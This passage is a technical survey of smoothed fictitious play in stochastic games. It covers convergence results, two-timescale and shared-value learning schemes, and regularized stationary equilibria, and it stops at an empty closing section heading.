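# Smoothed fictitious play in stochastic games: convergence guarantees and comparison with episodic learning schemes

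## Stochastic games, fictitious play and what smoothing does

Smoothed fictitious play is a rule for learning a game by playing it repeatedly. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, uses the counts to forecast the next action, and picks a reply at random, with most of the probability on the best reply to that forecast. Game theorists developed it in the 1990s to fix problems with fictitious play, an older rule from George W. Brown (1951) in which players don't deliberately randomize their replies.

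A stochastic game, or Markov game, has several states, and the players' actions affect both their rewards and which state comes next. Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Whether players who learn by fictitious play reach an equilibrium in such a game was long an open question. The existing positive results hold for particular kinds of game and differ in what they require of the players' memory and coordination.

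### States, payoffs and equilibrium

A two-player stochastic game consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ ∈ [0, 1). At each stage k = 0, 1, 2, … both players see the current state s and choose actions a and b at the same time. Player i receives the reward rⁱ(s, a, b), and the game moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) uses the example of firms competing for a market, which play one game against each other in every period and a sequence of such games over an infinite horizon.

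Each player wants to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards,

E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ],

where rₖ is her reward at stage k. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten stages away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The other common objective is the time-averaged payoff, the long-run limit of (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, which ignores any finite stretch of play and is harder to handle. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game*, zero-sum games of this kind have optimal strategies that depend on the state alone if the sequence of states is ergodic (roughly, play never gets trapped in one part of the game) under every such pair of strategies. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, proved that a value exists even without that condition, though near-optimal play may then have to depend on the history. Work on fictitious play in stochastic games has mostly kept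 to the discounted sum.

A strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, assigning one mixed action (a probability distribution over actions) to each state. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise her own expected payoff by switching strategies while the opponent's stays fixed. It is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no such switch gains more than ε. Nash's existence theorem for finite one-shot games does not establish that stochastic games have equilibria, because history-dependent strategies form an infinite-dimensional set. Shapley proved that a stationary equilibrium exists in every discounted two-player zero-sum stochastic game (one in which the players' rewards always sum to zero). Fink extended the result to any finite number of players with arbitrary rewards.

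Most of the theory works by cutting the long game into one-shot games. Suppose player i already knows what each state is worth to her, and write vⁱ(s′) for the worth of state s′. Then her choice in state s has the payoff

Qⁱ(s, a, b) = rⁱ(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) vⁱ(s′),

with the sum over all possible next states s′. This is the Q-function, and the one-shot game with these payoffs is the stage game of state s. It can look quite different from the game of immediate rewards. Take γ = 0.9 and two pairs of actions, one that pays 2 and leads to a worthless state, and one that pays nothing and leads to a state worth 5. Their stage-game payoffs are 2 and 4.5, so the pair with no immediate reward is the better one.

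Shapley also showed how to compute the values in the zero-sum case. His method starts from any guess at v, builds the stage game of every state, solves each one for its minimax value (the payoff player 1 can guarantee herself), and uses these values as the next guess. The value of a zero-sum game never changes by more than the largest change in its payoffs, and those payoffs weight future values by γ, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022) point out in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that general-sum games have no counterpart to this iteration, since different equilibria of the same stage game can give different payoffs. The method also doesn't describe how players learn, because it requires solving every stage game exactly at every step, which two self-interested players who watch each other's moves don't do.

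### Fictitious play and its defects

Now take a game with a single state and fixed payoffs, which the players repeat indefinitely. In fictitious play each of them assumes, usually wrongly, that the opponent draws every action from one unchanging mixed action. The natural estimate of that mixed action is the fraction of past rounds in which the opponent played each action. Let yₖ be player 1's estimate after k rounds, and write the opponent's action bₖ as a vector with a 1 for the action played and 0 elsewhere. The player does not have to remember the whole history, because

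yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + (bₖ − yₖ)/(k + 1).

If the opponent has played left in six of nine rounds and plays left again, the estimate for left rises from 0.667 by one tenth of the remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.7. Player 1 then plays a best response, an action that maximizes her expected payoff against the estimate. Player 2 does the same with an estimate xₖ of player 1. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs.

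Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these estimates converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the same in 1996 for games with any number of players who all receive the same payoff. In some other games the estimates cycle forever, as Shapley showed with an example in 1964.

Players' behaviour may not converge even where their estimates do. A best response is almost always a single action, so a tiny change in the estimate can flip it, and play itself can never settle on an equilibrium in which the players randomize. A clever opponent can also exploit the rule. Faure and Benaïm (2011), in *Consistency of vanishingly smooth fictitious play*, give an example in matching pennies, where player 1 earns 1 if the two coins match and 0 otherwise. She starts with a prior estimate of 1/3 heads and 2/3 tails, and the opponent alternates heads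 and tails, starting with heads. Each round shifts her estimate just enough to make her choose the wrong side in the next, so she never earns anything, while always showing heads would have earned her 1/2 a round on average.

### The smoothed best response

The repair is to pay the player a small bonus for randomizing. Write u₁(μ, y) for player 1's expected payoff when she uses the mixed action μ against the estimate y. Her smoothed best response B₁(y) is the mixed action μ that maximizes

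u₁(μ, y) + τ H(μ).

Here τ > 0 is the temperature and H is a strictly concave function whose slope becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero. Strict concavity makes the maximizer unique, and the infinite slope keeps every action in use. The standard choice of H is the entropy, −Σ μ(a) log μ(a). Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, shows that log μ(a) equals u₁(a, y)/τ plus a constant. Hence

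μ(a) = exp(u₁(a, y)/τ) / Σ exp(u₁(a′, y)/τ),

with the sum over all of the player's actions a′. This is the logit rule.

With two actions worth 1 and 0, the better one gets probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/τ)), where τ is the temperature. This is 0.88 at τ = 0.5 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. The probability depends only on the ratio of the payoff difference to the temperature, so multiplying all payoffs by five has the same effect as cutting τ from 0.5 to 0.1. A temperature can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs.

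Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps derived smoothing differently in 1993, from small random shocks to players' payoffs. Each player sees their own shocks and best-responds, so their behaviour looks random to an outside observer. For this reason, smoothed fictitious play is also commonly called stochastic fictitious play. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* (2002) that, under mild smoothness conditions, the choice probabilities produced by any such shocks also maximize expected payoff plus some deterministic concave term. The converse is false, because with four or more actions the term Σ log μ(a) gives choice probabilities that no random shock can reproduce. The logit rule can be derived either way, which is one reason for its popularity.

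Smoothing also protects the player against exploitation. Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 1995 that, for any η > 0, a player who uses the rule at a low enough temperature falls short of the best fixed action by at most η per round in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Faure and Benaïm proved that lowering the temperature over time drives η to zero if the temperature after n rounds falls no faster than n^(−ν), for some ν below 1. The guarantee fails if the temperature falls at the rate 1/n. Against the same alternating opponent, player 1 then wins about 42% of the odd rounds and 34% of the even ones in the long run, whereas tossing a coin would win her half.

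### The Nash distribution

When both players smooth their responses at a fixed temperature, learning cannot in general converge to an exact Nash equilibrium. Its natural limit is a pair of mixed actions (x\*, y\*) with x\* = B₁(y\*) and y\* = B₂(x\*), each the smoothed best response to the other. Such a pair is called a Nash distribution, a regularized equilibrium or, in the experimental literature, a quantal response equilibrium. It is an exact Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs include the bonus τH.

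In the original game it is an approximate one, and a short calculation gives the size of the error. Let player 1 consider some other mixed action μ. Since x\* maximizes payoff plus bonus,

u₁(μ, y\*) − u₁(x\*, y\*) ≤ τ (H(x\*) − H(μ)).

Entropy lies between 0 and log n when there are n actions, so no player can gain more than τ log n by deviating. With two actions and τ = 0.1, that is about 0.07. Sayin (2022), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games*, uses the qualitative result that a Nash distribution is an ε-Nash equilibrium, where ε goes to zero with τ. In a stochastic game, a player could collect this gain at every stage, so the bound grows to τ log n/(1 − γ), which is ten times as large when γ = 0.9. This holds provided the stage games use the values that the strategies actually yield.

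### Where smoothed play converges

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved convergence for four classes of repeated game, with guarantees of differing strength. The cleanest is for two-player zero-sum games, where, at any temperature, the estimates converge with probability one to the game's unique Nash distribution. This distribution is unique even if the original game has many equilibria, because the bonus breaks ties between equally good strategies.

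An equally strong result holds for symmetric two-player games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy. Such a strategy is a mixed action that puts positive probability on every action and earns more against any nearby mixed action than that nearby action earns against itself. In this version of the process, both players forecast from one pooled record of everyone's past play.

In potential games, all players' incentives follow a single common function, as they do when everyone receives the same payoff. There can be any number of players and several Nash distributions. The estimates approach the set of these distributions if the smoothing is regular enough; outside degenerate cases, they settle on a single stable one, which need not have the highest payoff. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, add that, for two players and low temperatures, equilibria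 in which both players randomize over all their actions are unstable in these games, so learning generically ends near a pure equilibrium.

The convergence guarantee is weakest for supermodular games. In these games, actions are ordered, and a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. Hofbauer and Sandholm could guarantee convergence to a Nash distribution only if that distribution is unique or the vector of estimates has at most two dimensions. In their example of how convergence may fail, five or more players form a ring and each wants to match the next. The average motion leads to one of the two coordinated outcomes from almost every starting point, but if the payoff shocks are small enough, it cycles from a thin set of starting points. Michel Benaïm had conjectured that random noise always pushes play off such sets, and had proved it under extra assumptions.

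These classes include more games than they seem to, because many changes to the payoffs do not change incentives. Adding a term to player 1's payoff that depends only on player 2's action does not change player 1's incentives, and multiplying her payoffs by a positive constant only changes her effective temperature. Hofbauer and Hopkins therefore work with rescaled zero-sum and rescaled common-payoff games, which include nearly every two-player game with two actions per player. They also prove a converse, that if an isolated equilibrium in which both players use all their actions is stable for every admissible smoothing term at low temperatures, the game must be a rescaled zero-sum game. In other games, a randomized equilibrium may be stable under one kind of smoothing, such as logit, and unstable under another.

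### How the proofs work

All of these results rest on stochastic approximation, a method that replaces a noisy process with shrinking steps by a differential equation. One more round changes the estimate of player 1's behaviour, on average, by (B₁(y) − x)/(k + 1), and likewise for player 2. As the steps shrink the random part averages out, and over long stretches the estimates stay close to solutions of

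dx/dt = B₁(y) − x,  dy/dt = B₂(x) − y.

The rest points of this motion are exactly the Nash distributions. Time in the equation grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so convergence can be very slow. Going from round 1,000 to round 10,000 takes only as much time in the equation as going from round 100 to round 1,000.

The remaining step is to show that the solutions go to rest points, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity that moves in one direction along every solution until the motion stops. For zero-sum games, Hofbauer and Hopkins use the total amount, bonus included, that the two players could still gain by switching from their average past behaviour to their smoothed best responses. This total is never negative and is zero only at the Nash distribution. For each player, its rate of change includes a term from the curvature of the bonus, which is negative away from equilibrium,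 and a term from the interaction between the players' adjustments. The interaction terms cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the total falls until it reaches zero. In a common-payoff game, the corresponding function is the common payoff plus both bonuses, and it rises.

A noisy process may fail to converge even when every solution of the differential equation for its average motion does. Hofbauer and Sandholm describe a point that moves clockwise round a circle and stops at a single rest point. Every solution of the equation ends there, but noise can push the process just past the rest point and start it on another lap, and this may happen infinitely often. A convergence proof has to rule this out. The existence of a Lyapunov function is not always enough to do so, which is why the result for potential games needs extra smoothness.

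### Payoffs that move while the players learn

The convergence results so far assume fixed payoffs. In a stochastic game, players face the stage game of their current state, and its payoffs include the values v of later states. Those values depend on how both players will act there, which they are still learning. In the earlier example, an action pair with no immediate reward was worth 4.5 because it led to a state worth 5. If the player's estimate of that state drops to 2, the pair is worth only 1.8. The alternative, worth 2, now ranks higher, although no reward or transition probability has changed. The tally for this state then mixes replies to the old stage game with replies to the new one.

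Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, makes the general point for reinforcement learning, the study of how a single agent learns from rewards. An agent can correctly treat the other players as part of its environment while their strategies stay fixed, but not when everyone is learning at once.

The stage games can also lose the zero-sum structure that the proofs depend on. Suppose the next state is a matching-pennies game in which the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and each player believes that the other shows heads 70% of the time. Player 1, who wants to match, expects to earn 0.4 from heads, while Player 2, who wants to differ, expects to earn 0.4 from tails. Their expected payoffs add up to 0.8 even though the game is zero-sum, so when they carry these values back to an earlier state, the stage game there no longer sums to zero. As Ozdaglar and colleagues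 note, the classical proof for zero-sum games then does not apply, and fictitious play need not converge in a general-sum game.

Every learning scheme for stochastic games has to deal with stage games that change as the values change. One remedy is two-timescale learning, in which the values change ever more slowly relative to the forecasts, so that the stage games look nearly fixed. Another is to divide play into blocks.

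### Three meanings of "episodic"

The word "episodic" can be confusing because it can describe a strategy that depends on the current state and on the substage, meaning the position within a block. Sayin divides the infinite horizon into epochs, with t stages in epoch t, and has the players keep a separate forecast for each state at each distance from the end of the epoch. Players may then need to play differently in the same state early in an epoch and at its last stage, after which the epoch has no further rewards. The definition of an episodic strategy also applies to episodes, which are blocks of a fixed length M.

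The word can also describe players who hold their strategies fixed for a whole block, gather data, and revise only when the block ends. "Phase" is a better name for such a block. Within a phase, each player faces an opponent whose strategy doesn't change, and both players' strategies can be stationary, with no dependence on the position in the phase.

In much of reinforcement learning, an episode is a complete run of a game, after which the game starts again from an initial state. Epochs and episodes of length M do not require a restart, and each block begins in the state where the previous one ended. Restarts guarantee that the players keep returning to the initial state. Without them, the states the players revisit depend on the transition probabilities and the players' own actions, and the players stop learning about any state they no longer visit.

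## Fictitious play with slowly updated values in zero-sum games

Fictitious play with two-timescale learning converges in zero-sum stochastic games even without smoothing. In *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2022) had each player estimate the opponent's strategy and the stage-game payoffs in every state, updating the payoff estimates more slowly. Players choose exact best responses, and the smoothed schemes build on this method by changing how players choose.

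### The two updates

Let y(s) be player 1's belief about player 2's mixed action in state s, and let Q¹(s, a, b) now stand for her current estimate of the stage-game payoffs. She values a state at what she would earn there by best-responding to her belief:

v¹(s) = maxₐ Σ y(s)(b) Q¹(s, a, b),

with the sum over the opponent's actions b. When the game is in state s, she plays an action that attains this maximum. She then sees the opponent's action bₖ and makes two revisions:

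y(s) ← y(s) + α_c (bₖ − y(s)),

Q¹(s, a, b) ← Q¹(s, a, b) + β_c [r¹(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v¹(s′) − Q¹(s, a, b)].

The second revision covers every pair of actions in state s, including pairs that nobody played. Player 2 revises its belief x(s) and its estimates Q² in the same way. Estimates for other states don't change. The step sizes α_c and β_c depend on c, the number of earlier visits to the state, so players still take large learning steps in a state they first reach late.

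Each player needs to know the transition probabilities and her own rewards. She doesn't need to know her opponent's rewards or that the game is zero-sum.

### Why the values must move more slowly

Both step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that each sums to infinity, since otherwise early mistakes would never fade. The ratio β_c/α_c must also go to zero, which separates the timescales.

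In their numerical example, Sayin and colleagues update beliefs with step size α_c = (1 + c)^(−0.51) and payoff estimates with step size β_c = 1/(1 + c). Over the 10,000 visits to a state that follow the first 10,000, the old payoff estimate's weight falls to one half, while the old belief's weight falls to about e^(−75). The players have in effect formed new beliefs many times over, each time against payoff estimates that hardly changed. Beliefs therefore have time to settle near an equilibrium of the current stage game, and the payoff estimates respond to these settled beliefs.

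These beliefs give more weight to recent actions. The ordinary empirical average, with α_c = 1/(c + 1), also satisfies the conditions if β_c shrinks a little faster, roughly like 1/(c log c).

Slowly updated values are sufficient for convergence but may not be necessary. In *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020) discuss an earlier model by Perkins in which players immediately recompute the value of every state from the current strategies. Perkins proved convergence only for sufficiently impatient players, but patient players might also converge. Ozdaglar and colleagues defend updating values more slowly than strategies as a description of behaviour by comparing it to evolutionary models, in which preferences change more slowly than choices. The analogy is loose because the values here are forecasts of future rewards, which a player might have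 good reason to revise quickly.

### Stage games that are not zero-sum

Slow values would be enough to finish the proof if every stage game were zero-sum. But when each player keeps her own estimates, both can expect to win, as in the matching-pennies example. Let D(s, a, b) = Q¹(s, a, b) + Q²(s, a, b) be the amount by which the players' estimates fail to cancel. The true rewards do cancel, so adding the two players' updates gives

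D(s, a, b) ← (1 − β_c) D(s, a, b) + β_c γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) [v¹(s′) + v²(s′)].

Joint optimism about later states thus feeds into the stage games of earlier ones. To show that it dies out, Sayin and colleagues first treat the payoff estimates in one state as fixed, as they nearly are on the beliefs' timescale. The beliefs then approximately follow the same differential equation as in smoothed fictitious play, but with exact best responses. Along this motion,

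d(v¹ + v²)/dt = −(v¹ + v²) + D(a\*, b\*),

where a\* and b\* are the current best responses. In a zero-sum stage game D is zero and v¹ + v² is never negative, so v¹ + v² decays exponentially to zero. This is Christopher Harris's proof from 1998 for ordinary zero-sum games. When D is not zero, the last term can keep v¹ + v² away from zero or even push it up.

The repair is to subtract the most that this term could contribute. Let m be the largest absolute value of D in the state, and choose a number λ strictly between 1 and 1/γ. The new Lyapunov function is

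V = max{0, v¹ + v² − λm}.

If m is positive, D(a\*, b\*) is less than λm, so v¹ + v² − λm falls whenever it is zero or more, and V goes to zero. V = 0 means only that the players' joint optimism is at most λ times the largest mismatch in their payoff estimates, so a zero of V need not be an equilibrium of the stage game.

That bound is enough once the values start to change. In the update of D, the new term is at most γλ times the largest mismatch in any state, apart from a vanishing error. A similar lower bound holds because v¹ + v² can't be less than −m. Since λ is below 1/γ, the factor γλ is below 1. For example, γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.1 give 0.88. The largest mismatch therefore shrinks towards zero, and the stage games become zero-sum in the limit. The players never use λ, which appears only in the proof.

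### From zero-sum stage games to equilibrium

A player who best-responds to any belief expects at least the minimax value of her estimated stage game. Sayin and colleagues show that v¹(s) exceeds this value by at most v¹(s) + v²(s) + m(s), a sum that now goes to zero. The update of Q¹ therefore becomes Shapley's value iteration with small steps and a vanishing error.

Shapley's contraction argument must be adapted to states that the game visits at irregular times. Suppose that, from some stage on, no entry of Q¹ is off by more than T. Each update moves an entry towards a target that is off by at most γT, plus the vanishing error. The step sizes sum to infinity, so the weight on the entry's old error tends to zero. At some later stage every entry is off by at most, say, (1 + γ)T/2, and the argument can be repeated with this smaller bound. The states can be visited in any order, as long as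 each is visited infinitely often. John Tsitsiklis used this kind of argument in 1994 for Q-learning, in which a single agent learns the values of its actions from experience.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum discounted games with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that both players follow the scheme with the step sizes above and that the game visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Under these conditions, the distance from the beliefs to the set of stationary Nash equilibria goes to zero with probability one, and the payoff estimates converge to the equilibrium Q-functions. If the equilibrium is unique, the beliefs converge to it. The players' actions can keep switching, as in ordinary fictitious play.

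The assumption about visits limits which games qualify. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that it holds if play can get from any state to any other in finitely many stages whatever the players do. It is not enough for some actions to lead to a state, because players who best-respond may never choose those actions. A player who wrongly believes that a state is bad for her may avoid it and never correct the mistake.

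A corollary extends the result to games that are nearly zero-sum. If the sum of the two rewards never exceeds d in absolute value, the payoff estimates end up within d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²) of their minimax values. This guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.8, the bound is about 56d, while rewards between −1 and 1 produce Q-values between −5 and 5, so the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.18.

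### Learning without a model

In the model-free version, players know neither their reward functions nor the transition probabilities. They still see the state, their own reward and the opponent's action. After moving from state s to state s′, player 1 updates only the entry for the pair of actions just played,

Q¹(s, a, b) ← Q¹(s, a, b) + β [r + γ v¹(s′) − Q¹(s, a, b)],

where r is the reward she received, and the observed next state stands in for the average over possible ones. The step size β now depends on how often this pair has occurred in this state. To keep all pairs in use, each player picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε.

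This version requires stronger conditions on the step sizes. Their squares must have finite sums, so that the noise from random transitions averages out, and β_c must decrease steadily. The timescales must also remain separate for pairs that occur in only a fraction of the visits to a state, because the count for such a pair lags behind the count for the state, so its step size is larger. Sayin and colleagues therefore require that the ratio of β after mc occurrences to α_c goes to zero for every fraction m. The step sizes α_c = (c + 1)^(−p) and β_c = (c + 1)^(−q) with 1/2 < p < q ≤ 1 satisfy all these conditions.

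Because players never stop exploring, they converge only to the neighbourhood of an equilibrium. If R is the largest absolute reward, the paper's bound on what a player could still gain by deviating from the limiting beliefs works out at

4εR(1 + γ)²/(γ(1 − γ)⁴).

The bound is proportional to ε, but the constant is large. In the paper's example, where γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, the bound is about 200R, although no deviation in such a game can gain more than 10R. The bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.001. Sayin and colleagues remark that letting ε shrink at a suitable rate would give exact convergence.

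### A numerical example

The simulated game has three states, four actions per player in each state and a discount factor of 0.8. Sayin and colleagues randomly generated the rewards and transition probabilities so that players prefer some states to others and have to weigh immediate rewards against where the game goes next. They used the step sizes given earlier, and in the model-free run each player explored with probability 0.02.

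In both runs, the two players' value estimates approached the minimax value of every state, and the sum of these estimates approached zero. Convergence was slower and noisier in the model-free run. One reason is that a pair of actions the players reach only when both explore comes up about once in 40,000 visits to its state. The model-free estimates did far better than the theoretical bound, which is vacuous at these settings. But the example covers only one small game and includes no run in which values and beliefs update equally fast, so it provides no evidence that values need to update more slowly than beliefs.

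The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and a one-state game shows how slow the scheme can be. Suppose player 1 chooses between rewards of 1 and 0, player 2 has no choice, and player 1's initial estimates are both too low by the same amount. Each update removes a fraction (1 − γ)β_c of the error. With β_c = 1/(1 + c), the error falls like c^(−(1−γ)), so at γ = 0.8 halving it takes 32 times as many visits. A larger β_c would speed this up, but β_c has to stay well below α_c. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later proved finite-time bounds for a related smoothed scheme in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*.

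### Earlier schemes with one shared value

The first convergent version of fictitious play for discounted stochastic games is much older. *Fictitious play applied to sequences of games and discounted stochastic games* (Vrieze and Tijs, 1982) used a single list of state values for both players, and *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) sets out the method in full. At every step, the method adds one action per player in every state, even in states where no real play takes place. Each new action is a best reply to the payoffs accumulated so far. The value of a state then becomes the smaller of its previous value and the average payoff of player 1's best fixed action.

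The value estimates start at or above the true values and can only fall. Vrieze shows that they never drop below the true values, so they must converge, and the stage games converge with them. The proof then needs a generalization of Robinson's theorem to show that fictitious play still finds the value and optimal strategies when the payoff matrix changes from step to step but approaches a limit. No separation of timescales is necessary, because the stage games already converge when the estimates never increase and are bounded below.

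Leslie and colleagues call this dynamic "somewhat unnatural" because it relies on very specific starting beliefs. A safe starting value is easy to find, since the largest reward divided by 1 − γ is always high enough. It is harder to see why player 2 would adopt a value computed from player 1's best fixed action, or why either player would hold an estimate that can never rise. The method makes more sense as a way of computing a solution, which is how Vrieze presents it. Each step only finds the largest or smallest entry of a list, while Shapley's iteration solves a linear program for every state.

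Leslie and colleagues kept the shared value but let it move in both directions. Their model runs in continuous time and scales rewards by 1 − γ, so that values are on the same scale as rewards. If u(s) is the shared value of state s to player 1, and f(s) is the payoff of the current pair of mixed actions in the stage game built from u, then

du(s)/dt = (f(s) − u(s))/t.

Meanwhile, each mixed action moves towards the current best response at a constant rate, so u changes ever more slowly by comparison. Player 2's value is always −u, which keeps every stage game exactly zero-sum. Harris's argument then needs only a small extra term for the drift in u, and the strategies converge to the set of stationary equilibria in every discounted zero-sum game.

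They also state that the error in u shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, which can't be right in general. In the one-state game above, if player 1 already plays the better action and u starts at 0, the error is exactly t^(−(1−γ)), which shrinks much more slowly than 1/t.

In this first model, players adjust their strategies in all states at once and know each other's mixed actions. In a second version, which is closer to actual play, the game moves between states in real time, and players revise their beliefs only about the current state but update u in every state. For this version, Leslie and colleagues require every transition to have positive probability under every pair of actions. The conclusion is also weaker than convergence with probability one. For any tolerance μ and any late enough time T, values and beliefs stay within μ of equilibrium from time μT to time T with probability above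 1 − μ. A variant of the first model raises the discount factor towards 1 even more slowly than the values move, and u then converges to the limit of the discounted values.

Both lines of work concern discounted zero-sum games. Outside that setting, *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics in Identical Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2022) extends fictitious play to stochastic games in which all players receive the same payoff. *Fictitious play in stochastic games* (Schoenmakers, Flesch and Thuijsman, 2007) gives a two-state general-sum example with time-averaged payoffs in which a different version of fictitious play never converges.

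### What a shared value assumes

To compute u, a player must evaluate the current pair of beliefs, including the opponent's belief about her. Both players see every action, so she can reconstruct that belief if she knows where it started and how the opponent weights old observations. The players must also start from the same u and know that the game is zero-sum, so that one player's value is the negative of the other's. They must agree on this setup before play but need not communicate during it.

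The players' agreement on starting values matters less than it seems. If they evaluate the same pair of beliefs but start from different values, the rewards cancel when their two updates are added. The remaining disagreement is discounted by γ as it passes from state to state, so it dies out.

The more demanding assumption is that both players value a state by what their past behaviour would earn. A player who intends to best-respond expects at least as much, and usually more until play reaches equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues consider a variant in which players form beliefs about their own strategies and value states in this shared way. If the players' initial estimates sum to zero, every stage game stays zero-sum and convergence follows from standard two-timescale theory, but they reject the variant as unnatural. In their own scheme, each player values states using her own best response,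 so the convergence proof needs the new Lyapunov function. The scheme still requires some coordination, because the theorem assumes that both players use the same step sizes.

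## Smoothed fictitious play when payoffs and transitions are unknown

Leslie and colleagues' shared values are a demanding requirement for the players, but allow one scheme to cover two very different kinds of game. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, combined such values with smoothed best responses and proved convergence in zero-sum games and in identical-interest games, where all players receive the same reward. Their players don't have to know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance, because they can estimate both during play, even from noisy rewards.

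### Two coupled updates

Like Leslie and colleagues' model, the scheme multiplies rewards by 1 − γ. If uⁱ(s′) is player i's estimate of the value of state s′, the stage game in state s has the payoffs

Fⁱ(s, a, b) = (1 − γ) rⁱ(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) uⁱ(s′).

Baudin and Laraki call this the auxiliary game. Identical-interest games may have any number of players, but two are enough to show how the scheme works. Let x(s) and y(s) be the frequencies with which players 1 and 2 have used their actions in state s. When the game is in state s, player 1 draws her action from the mixed action μ that maximizes

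F¹(s, μ, y(s)) + τ h¹(μ, y(s)),

where h¹ is her smoothing term. It may depend on both players' mixed actions. If her own action enters it only through entropy, she follows the logit rule.

After stage n, the players make two updates:

x(s) ← x(s) + (a − x(s))/c,

uⁱ(s) ← uⁱ(s) + β/(n + 1) · [Fⁱ(s, x(s), y(s)) + τ hⁱ(x(s), y(s)) − uⁱ(s)].

The first update applies only to the current state, which the game has now visited c times, and y(s) changes in the same way. The second update applies to every state at every stage. With β = 1, a state's value is the average, over all stages so far, of what the players' recorded behaviour would have earned there, including the bonus for randomizing. In a game with one state, the value adds the same constant to every payoff, so the scheme reduces to ordinary smoothed fictitious play.

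The step sizes for the frequencies and the value both shrink like 1/n. If the game spends a fifth of its time in some state, the frequencies there move in steps of about 5/n and the value in steps of β/n. The ratio of the two step sizes stays fixed, whereas in two-timescale learning it would go to zero.

### Estimating the game from play

Players who don't know the rewards or transition probabilities replace them in Fⁱ with estimates and leave the rest of the scheme unchanged. For every state and every pair of actions, a player records the average reward she received and how often each next state followed. The noise in her rewards must have bounded variance and, given the history, mean zero.

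Each player must therefore see the state, her own reward and the other players' actions, but she need not see their rewards. She uses the others' actions to forecast their behaviour and to identify which entry in her table each reward belongs to. Baudin and Laraki left open the problem of learning without this information.

The model-free scheme of Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar requires the same observations but stores less. In a game the size of their example, with three states and four actions per player, each player keeps 48 payoff estimates. Baudin and Laraki's players keep 48 average rewards and 144 transition frequencies. The extra storage lets them recompute every stage game whenever the values change, including the payoffs of action pairs that nobody has played recently.

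Smoothing also provides the exploration needed for the estimates, since every action keeps a positive probability, but that probability can be tiny. Suppose each player has two actions whose stage-game payoffs differ by 1. Both players choose the worse action together about once in 70 visits at τ = 0.5, and about once in 485 million visits at τ = 0.1. A low temperature brings the limit closer to a true Nash equilibrium, but players may wait impractically long for data on some action pairs.

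The alternative to smoothing is to play exact best responses and explore at random with a small fixed probability, as Sayin and colleagues' players do. Baudin and Laraki prefer smoothing because it protects a player from exploitation in a repeated game, whereas occasional random moves do not. They don't prove a similar protection for stochastic games, where the right benchmark is unclear.

### Regularized stationary equilibrium

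The limit of the scheme is a regularized stationary equilibrium, a stationary Nash equilibrium of the game in which players also receive the bonus for randomizing at every stage. This equilibrium extends the Nash distribution to stochastic games, and every finite stochastic game has at least one.

Baudin and Laraki's definition adds a bonus τh to each stage reward. But their scheme scales the rewards by 1 − γ and not the bonus, so the bonus that matches the scheme's limit is τh/(1 − γ), which is ten times as large when γ = 0.9. At that γ, a temperature of 0.01 in their scheme has the same effect as a temperature of 0.1 in a stage game with unscaled rewards.

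The players can't choose their smoothing terms independently. In an identical-interest game they must all use the same function h, for example the sum of their entropies. In a zero-sum game one player's function must be the negative of the other's. With entropies, player 1 adds her own and subtracts player 2's, and player 2 does the reverse. The payoffs then remain identical or zero-sum after the smoothing terms are added.

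In a one-shot game, the opponent's part of the bonus is harmless because a player can't affect it. In a stochastic game, it enters the state values, and the player can affect which state comes next. Suppose two states in a zero-sum game earn player 1 the same rewards, but player 2 randomizes evenly between two actions in the first and almost always plays one action in the second. Player 1 then rates the first state lower by about 0.69τ for each stage spent there, so she has a slight incentive to avoid it.

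Each player therefore has to know the form and weight of the other's smoothing term and include it in her own values. Smoothed fictitious play in a repeated game does not require this coordination. If each player counted only her own entropy, the players would value states differently, and their stage games would no longer be exactly identical-interest or zero-sum.

It also makes the limit a slightly worse approximation to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. With entropy bonuses and n and m actions for the two players, the total bonus at any stage varies by at most τ(log n + log m). No player can therefore gain more than

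τ(log n + log m)/(1 − γ)

by deviating, in payoffs scaled like single rewards. The term log m comes from the opponent's bonus. With two actions each, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.14, which is not negligible if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### What the theorems guarantee

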